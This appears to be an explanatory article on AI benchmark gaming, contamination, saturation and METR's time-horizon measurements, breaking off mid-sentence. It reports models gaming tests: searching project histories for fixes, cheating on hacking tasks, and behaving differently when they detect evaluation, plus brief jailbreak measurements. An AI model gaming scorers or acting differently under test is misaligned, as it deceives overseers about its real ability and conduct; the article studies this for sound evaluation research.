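# Adversarial evaluations of AI models: how they resist gaming and what it costs to keep them current

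## What an evaluation measures and how its score can be gamed

An evaluation gives an AI model tasks and measures its behaviour. A benchmark is an evaluation published for others to reuse, with a set of tasks and a scoring rule. AI companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, and customers use them to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Benchmarks also influence research. A neural network's wide lead on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, set off the deep learning boom in 2012, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

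In an adversarial evaluation, people or programs choose tasks to make the tested model fail, whereas most benchmarks give every model the same questions. Evaluators use this design because fixed lists of questions become less useful as models improve, and because some serious failures are too rare for a fixed list to catch. In either kind of evaluation, a model's score can rise without the model getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

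### A coding task and its parts

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026. Each problem is based on an issue that someone reported in open-source software and a programmer later resolved. For example, someone reported that the login function in Django, a Python framework for building websites, queried the database even when a login attempt included no username. The programmer added two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

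The evaluation turns this episode into a test with five parts. The instruction is the text of the report, which the model gets with Django's code as it stood before the repair. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, runs it and records what it does. The target model is the model being evaluated, which produces a change to the code. The scorer, here a program, determines whether the attempt counts as a success. It runs some tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and others that passed before and must still pass. The model never sees either group. The reported score is the share of the 500 problems on which every test passes.

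*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluation as a function E: X → Y, from the evidence the evaluator admits (X) to a judgment (Y). In the Django task, the evidence is the changed code and the judgment is pass or fail. How the model arrived at the change does not affect the judgment, even if the harness recorded every step.

All five parts can go wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. The original repair fixed three issues, but the instruction describes only one of them and the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed. In another task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the instruction, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails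 too. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The share across all 500 problems in the benchmark is probably much lower, because the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble with.

Scorers also err in the model's favour. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault reviewers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its recommendation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) addresses both kinds of error by proposing that a scorer should test exactly what the task states.

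The harness can matter more than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected published results on SWE-Bench Pro. With one standard harness, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing only the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4%, a gain about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. On a test of customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness could change how the models ranked, though it used only 15 tasks for each combination.

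Flaws in the harness and the scorer can also combine to lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other problems, the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% with corrected scoring and tasks and a less restrictive harness.

A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so its score depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose a model solves a task in half of its attempts. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@10, is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.1%. A developer can publish whichever of these three figures suits its purpose.

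*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a score as a joint property of the model, the harness, the effort put into drawing out the model's ability, the sample of tasks, and whatever the model had already seen of those tasks. Leaderboards usually print only the model's name and score. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that AI companies now publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling used. Ganhotra proposes publishing an audit trail with every leaderboard, including audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

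### Average failures and worst failures

SWE-bench Verified is a static test, meaning an evaluation whose tasks are fixed before the model is seen and do not change. Such a test estimates an average. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on task x and 0 if it succeeds. With n sampled tasks, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ).

If the tasks are a random sample of what users ask for, p̂ estimates how often the model fails its users, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a true failure rate of p = 20% and n = 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes.

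A test on randomly sampled conversations will probably miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of containing even one such case. Over a billion conversations, the model would give the advice about 10,000 times. These sizes are realistic, since Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Even if a test of 1,000 random conversations finds no failures, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

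An adversarial evaluation looks for a model's worst failure rather than its average performance. It has a space of possible tasks, a measure of how bad a failure is, and a budget of B attempts, and its result is the worst failure among those B. The evaluator can choose each attempt based on earlier ones, which makes the search far more efficient than random sampling. An early study, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), tested programs that controlled a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. Its search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing needed.

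The search can't estimate the model's failure rate, because someone chose its tasks expecting them to cause trouble. The share that fail therefore reflects the skill of the search as well as the weakness of the model. The result also depends on B, the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of B independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, which is 98% when p = 1% and B = 392.

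An attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the best of them complied, while the second drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a Meta model plain, undisguised requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output highly variable. Counting only the best response to each request, they reached 83%, close to the 88% achieved by the best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study, though the two studies used different judges. They add that much adversarial testing is meant to show that a failure is possible, which takes only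 one genuine example, rather than to measure anything.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which sampling from a fixed population measures the failure rate but misses rare events, while a targeted search finds extreme cases but not their probability. A test at OpenAI gives some idea of the effect of losing that probability. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. Among kinds whose frequency then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the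 new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Williams and colleagues were testing their own method, and part of the analysis looked back at earlier releases. They still consider adversarial prompts crucial for stress-testing.

### Four ways to raise a score

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. There are four main routes.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.2 model the number of a Django task and part of its description, the model reproduced the fix a programmer had written.

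A developer can also choose the best of many scores. If twenty equally good versions of a model each solve about half of 500 tasks, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about four points above that version's true level by luck alone.

Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scorer instead of doing the task. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that coding models searched a project's history for the programmer's later fix instead of working one out themselves.

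Finally, Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so good conduct in a staged scenario may not carry over to ordinary use.

Contamination and the choice among scores come mostly from the developer, while reward hacking and test-dependent behaviour come from the model. None of the four requires an intention to deceive. A developer could train on test questions on purpose, but more often a program that collects text from the web picks up the questions too. SWE-bench draws its problems from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models, then found it in models from Anthropic and Google. The choice among scores can be just as innocent, since engineers are doing their job when they try several harnesses and keep the one that works best.

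Models usually learn to game scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever the scorer rewarded. If some training tasks leave the answer in the files, models can be rewarded for looking for it. Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that models learned this way, which is plausible, though the experiment did not trace the behaviour to its origin. Faulty scorers can also teach models to ignore instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The tasks asked the model to reach a stated threshold, but the scorer required it to exceed that threshold. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it, so training on those tasks would have unintentionally rewarded disobedience.

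The right remedy depends on why the score is inflated. A rule against training on test questions deters developers from doing it deliberately, but it does little to keep a web crawl from accidentally copying the questions into the training data, and nothing to stop a model that has learned to look for the answer.

### Why pressure on a score makes it less reliable

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) gives the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas adds that the law applies especially strongly to AI because most current AI methods essentially optimise a metric.

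A score can be written as S = A + E, where A is the ability the test is meant to measure and E is everything else, such as luck, leaked answers and flaws in the scorer. Picking the model with the highest S partly selects for high E. If A and E vary independently across models and follow normal distributions, then on average a fraction Var(E) / (Var(A) + Var(E)) of the winner's lead over the average model comes from E. When E accounts for a tenth of the variance, a ten-point lead contains one point of error on average. Stricter selection, such as picking the best of a larger group of models, tends to produce a larger lead and therefore more points of error.

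Training against a scorer is worse than selecting models by its scores because training can create new errors. A model that has never encountered a particular scorer will rarely find its flaws by chance. Over thousands of training attempts against that scorer, a model finds the flaws and comes to rely on them, especially once real gains in ability become harder to get than another exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes building exploits for existing benchmarks without any contaminated training data, and concludes that the scorers themselves fail under this kind of pressure.

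The routes also reinforce one another. A test that requires the name get_annotation is unfair to a model that has only read the instruction, but easy for one that has seen the original repair. OpenAI found that models with prior exposure were more likely to succeed for this reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from a later version of Django. The tests required that parameter, but the instruction did not explicitly ask for it.

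This is also why a test stops being independent evidence once a developer has used it in training. The step from "solved 80% of these 500 tasks" to "solves about 80% of tasks like these" is sound only if nobody shaped the model to fit the 500. Once the model has been trained on them, a correct answer may reflect either an ability that extends to other tasks or a memory of this one, and the score doesn't show which. Removing exact copies from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because a test can also leak through near-duplicates and repeated queries to the scorer (*BAITBENCH*, 2026).

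Even a test that reveals only scores gives away some information about its answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can submit k random answer sheets to a test of n yes-or-no questions, reverse every sheet that scored below half, and take a majority vote. The combined sheet will tend to beat chance on this test but not on others. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst-case error in the score as proportional to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double the possible error and four times as many questions halve it.

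In practice, revealing only the scores on a test has done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants tuned their programs for months against a public ranking. It compared that ranking with results on a second test that the organisers used only once, and found little sign of serious overfitting. This is good evidence that reusing a test does not always make its scores unreliable. The evidence is weaker for language models, because Kaggle's contestants saw only their scores on the hidden answers, whereas the public web text used to train a model may include both the questions and the answers.

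One response is a dynamic benchmark, an evaluation whose maintainers replace or add tasks over time. Questions written after the training data was collected restore the independence that older questions lost. They do not fix a scorer that accepts half a solution, because the same scorer grades them. An adversarial evaluation with new tasks for each model also leaves no list to memorise, but only until the developer trains on the failures it found. Those failures then become a static test, and a model that passes them may have learned nothing about similar cases.

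## Why fixed tests stop telling frontier models apart

A fixed test becomes less useful over time even if nobody games it. As models improve, the best ones answer nearly every question correctly and their scores cluster just below the maximum, which evaluators call saturation. A saturated test can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it can't rank frontier models, the most capable ones at the time.

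### How a question stops being informative

Suppose two models take the same test of n questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The gap between their scores is (b − c)/n. Questions that both models pass, or both fail, cancel out. A standard check of whether the gap is more than luck therefore uses only the questions on which the models differ:

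z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A z above about 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If one model scores 96% on a 500-question test, another scores 95%, and both fail 15 of the same questions, then b is 10 and c is 5. The models get the same result on the other 485 questions, so those questions don't help show which model is better. Here z is 1.3, so the one-point lead could easily be luck.

In the simplest version of item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, the information a question yields about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. That is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 25 of the easy questions to learn as much as from one of the harder ones. A question that models almost always fail is just as uninformative,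 though it may become useful when better models arrive.

Mistakes in the answer key lower the score that a model can earn by answering correctly. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%. Models bunched at 94% can then gain only about one more point by being right, even though the leaderboard seems to leave room for six. A score of 98% would be suspicious, since the model must have reproduced some of the mistakes.

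### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common saturation is and which benchmark properties are associated with it. The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, taken largely from the reports that major developers publish with new models. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, size, languages, answer format and authorship, and the analysis relates 14 of these to saturation.

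A benchmark is saturated, by their definition, when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems reachable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may cause scores to spread out again. The definition does not use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

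To apply the definition, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test of n questions, and divide the gap by a standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R measures the spread of the top five scores relative to the standard error. S is near 1 when those scores lie within the margin of error and near 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

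That count depends heavily on the √n in the formula, where the textbook standard error has n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but this treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. With the textbook formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which they would class as low saturation, even though an ordinary significance test still could not separate the first model from the fifth. In their own check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes under the textbook formula. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changes much less. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about whether close to half of them are saturated.

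The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly update its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79% on it. It is one of the 29, even though Akhtar and colleagues describe its case as stagnation.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age alone is not statistically significant, but age is a clearer predictor in a regression that controls for the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With the same scores, a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower S.

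Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found that hiding test data gave no protection against saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their data private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing values of the index instead of counting saturated benchmarks is a little more sensitive, but four cases can't rule out a large benefit. A better reason to expect hidden tests to saturate eventually is that secrecy prevents memorisation but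 doesn't stop models from getting better at the subject.

Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after long use. Expert authorship may not be the cause, though, because experts tend to write harder questions, and harder questions take longer to saturate whoever writes them. The study included benchmarks from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports, so a test that saturated within a few months of release had little chance of being included. If many tests saturated that quickly, the study makes benchmarks look more durable than they are.

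### Mathematics, coding and hacking

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated.

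Almost every problem was too hard to separate models when the best score was 5%, and too easy when it reached 97.6%. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a steady exponential rate over those 14 months, the best score was between 20% and 80%, where a test is most informative, for only about six months. Mathematicians wrote the problems, so expert authorship did not guarantee that the test would stay useful for long.

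Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when it means models have mastered the task. But near-perfect scores on well-defined problems don't show that models have mastered the work around those problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

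Faulty tasks limited the score a model could realistically reach on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of the faulty tests and leaked answers described earlier. The company's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%. This limit is approximate, because a model can pass some faulty tasks by luck, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults.

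Leaked answers can also distort the ranking near that ceiling. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on the full benchmark. When leading models are only a few points apart, prior exposure to answers could determine their order.

Models have also overtaken the public tests of hacking ability. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) cites David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI to test security. Slater said that the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the team considered those benchmarks "useless". He has a commercial interest in impressive agents, but later results from a government tester are consistent with his account. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In December 2026, Kovacs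 (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

A hacking test can also appear solved before models have mastered it. Anthropic called Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, saturated when its Claude Opus 4.6 model passed nearly all of them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported this without auditing for cheating. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and examined each attempt. Cheating, such as looking up a published solution, contributed to 37.1% of the passes. Without those passes, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%.

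### Measuring ability in human hours

A test score reported as a percentage can't rise above 100. METR avoids this limit by reporting a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, starts with people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

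P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)]).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. If β is 0.7, the model succeeds on 33% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of solving a two-hour task also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

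METR's time-horizon scale has no maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits what it can measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, h, METR needs tasks shorter and longer than h, including some long enough that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others take.

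The larger set soon had too few long tasks as well. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the data barely showed at what task length the model's success rate falls. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2024 (one doubling every 89 days). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

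For its November 2026 update, METR used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A nearly saturated test can mislead forecasters. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called that prediction much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, partly because of that single estimate, which had a very wide interval. The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the first forecast, but the new tasks differ from the old ones, so this is not a clean test of either prediction.

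### Criticisms of the time horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from the end of 2025, objects that very few tasks determined that year's results. It counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons then fell. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because its failure on all six tasks of two to four hours pulled the curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests.

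Public descriptions of the tasks' topics add a risk of gaming. A developer that trains on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems for any reason will raise its model's horizon more than its ability at other work. The essay does not accuse developers of doing this to influence METR's results.

The essay also suggests that METR's choice of curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves also give an exponential trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. If so, the trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of curve, but small differences in raw scores become large differences in hours. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's, although their raw scores were 75% and 70%.

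Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range the relation is close to the one METR assumes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's horizons are well above 30 minutes, which is reassuring for recent comparisons.

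The human times are uncertain too, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

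If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the trend line on a logarithmic scale moves up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the public data can't test, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the published trend.

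Changing the tasks has moved the doubling time more than the reanalysis did by varying the treatment of human times. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a drop of about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimate is therefore fairly reliable for a given set of tasks but less so across sets.

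### How long a new test will last

The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how soon a new set of tasks will run out. If the horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it reaches the longest task, of length T, after

L = D × log₂(T/h) months.

Suppose an evaluator builds tasks of up to 160 hours, or four working weeks. With a horizon of 27 hours, T/h is 5.9, which is 2.57 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the test lasts 9.2 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

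| Assumption | Remaining life |
|---|---|
| Horizon 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, tasks up to 160 hours | 9.2 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times higher (62 hours) | 4.9 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times lower (12 hours) | 13.6 months |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 18.0 months |
| The longest tasks take 320 hours | 12.8 months |
| The longest tasks must stay at least four times the horizon | 2.0 months |

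Doubling the length of the longest tasks extends a test's useful life by only one doubling time, here 3.6 months, so an evaluator who relies on this method has to do it about three times a year. Timing one person on one 160-hour task takes four working weeks, not counting failed attempts.

The last row of the table matters most in practice. The formula treats a test as useful until the horizon reaches the length of its longest tasks. By then the model solves half of even those tasks, and the horizon estimate becomes unreliable well before that, because the evaluator needs a good number of tasks that the model usually fails. If the longest tasks must be at least four times the horizon, so that the model fails about 80% of them, the 160-hour test stays useful for only two months. Nine months is therefore close to an upper limit, unless progress slows or today's horizon is an overestimate.

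The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures of ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a program can easily check answers, and developers can train models against those checks. METR's tasks are largely of this kind. A test of work that is harder to check might last longer, though it would also be harder to score.

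Finally, the formula assumes that longer tasks keep getting harder, which Cotra doubts is true of very long ones. People can rarely split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but they routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If models can do the same, a 160-hour task may be little more than a series of shorter ones, and a model that reliably handles 40-hour tasks might complete it long before its measured horizon reaches 160 hours.

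## Hidden and regularly replaced questions

Harder tasks delay saturation, but they leak like any others once published. Evaluators therefore keep questions secret, replace them on a schedule, or both. These measures work well against memorised answers but do less to stop a developer from choosing or tuning a model by its scores. They also make results harder for outsiders to check and to compare over time.

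### How much leaked questions inflate a score

To measure contamination, an evaluator needs a second test that is just as hard as the first and that no model can have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, GSM1k, built to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a quality audit and a step to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, 1,205 problems remained.

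They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop more (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

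The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination matters most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. That would also explain why leaked answers still helped GPT-5.2 on hard coding tasks.

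### Keeping answers out of the training data

A model receives the questions in a private test set only during the evaluation, so web crawlers can't copy them. But testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers typically don't train on such data, but held back a small number of finished problems as a precaution. If a model does much better on the used problems than on this reserve, the used ones have probably leaked. Hidden tests also saturate as models improve.

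A public test can carry a marker string, a long random sequence of characters in each of its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. If a trained model can complete the string from its first few characters, the string was in its training data, although perhaps only on a page that discusses the marker. This method takes almost no effort, but it only guards against accidental training on the test. A developer who wants a higher score can ignore the string, and the search misses questions that people have copied into forum posts and translations without it.

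Another approach is to use questions that are newer than the training data. LiveBench takes its questions from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench collects newly released programming problems. The evaluator compares each question's publication date with the model's training cutoff. Comparing a model's results on older and newer questions can also expose memorisation. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. That difference is too large to be luck, though the recent problems may also have been harder.

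A recent date does not guarantee that a question is new to the model. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Uncheatable Eval* that models may have seen earlier copies of the same content, and that information about when training data ends can be incomplete. The next generation of models can also train on this month's questions, so someone has to pay for new ones.

A program can produce new questions much more cheaply. One GSM8k problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A program can replace the first three numbers with random ones for every evaluation, so remembering "624" no longer helps. But a model that has memorised the method (multiply the three numbers together, then by 52) will pass every version. Zhang and colleagues object to program-generated tests in general because such tests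 cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

### Tests made from new text

Newly published text offers more variety than a template, and a program can turn it into questions without human writers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, describes ArxivRoll, which builds a new test every six months from recent research papers in eight fields. The program selects passages with few formulas or tables and makes three kinds of question. In sequencing, the model chooses the correct order of shuffled sentences. In cloze, it matches missing sentences to gaps. In prediction, it picks the true next sentence from among distractors. Liang and colleagues use each test for one round of evaluation, then publish it and mark it as expired, so that others can reproduce the results.

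The program's tests give fairly consistent scores. When it built 32 tests from the same computer science papers, one Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. Model rankings also resembled those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with rank correlations of 0.76 for sequencing, 0.61 for cloze and 0.73 for prediction.

Liang and colleagues also try to measure how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For a public test with score P and a new test in the same field with score N, they calculate

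2(P − N) / (P + N),

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 60% on the public test and 20% on the new one gets 1.0. Their "rugged score" averages this ratio over the matched fields and adds a similar ratio for tests without a match. It ranged from 0.48 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.41 for Qwen2.5-72B.

These figures are weak evidence of cheating. The public and new tests measure different skills, so even an uncontaminated model could score differently on them. The evaluation also cut answers off after 50 tokens (a few dozen words) and required an exact match. Random guessing on the four-option sequencing questions should score about 25%, but Qwen2.5-72B scored between 18% and 22%. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 29%. Scores that far below chance suggest that some models failed to answer in the expected format, which the rugged score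 counts as overestimation.

Uncheatable Eval, which Tan and colleagues published in September 2026, has no questions at all. It measures how well a model predicts new text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store likely text in fewer bits. For a text of N bytes with tokens x₁, x₂, …, the compression rate is

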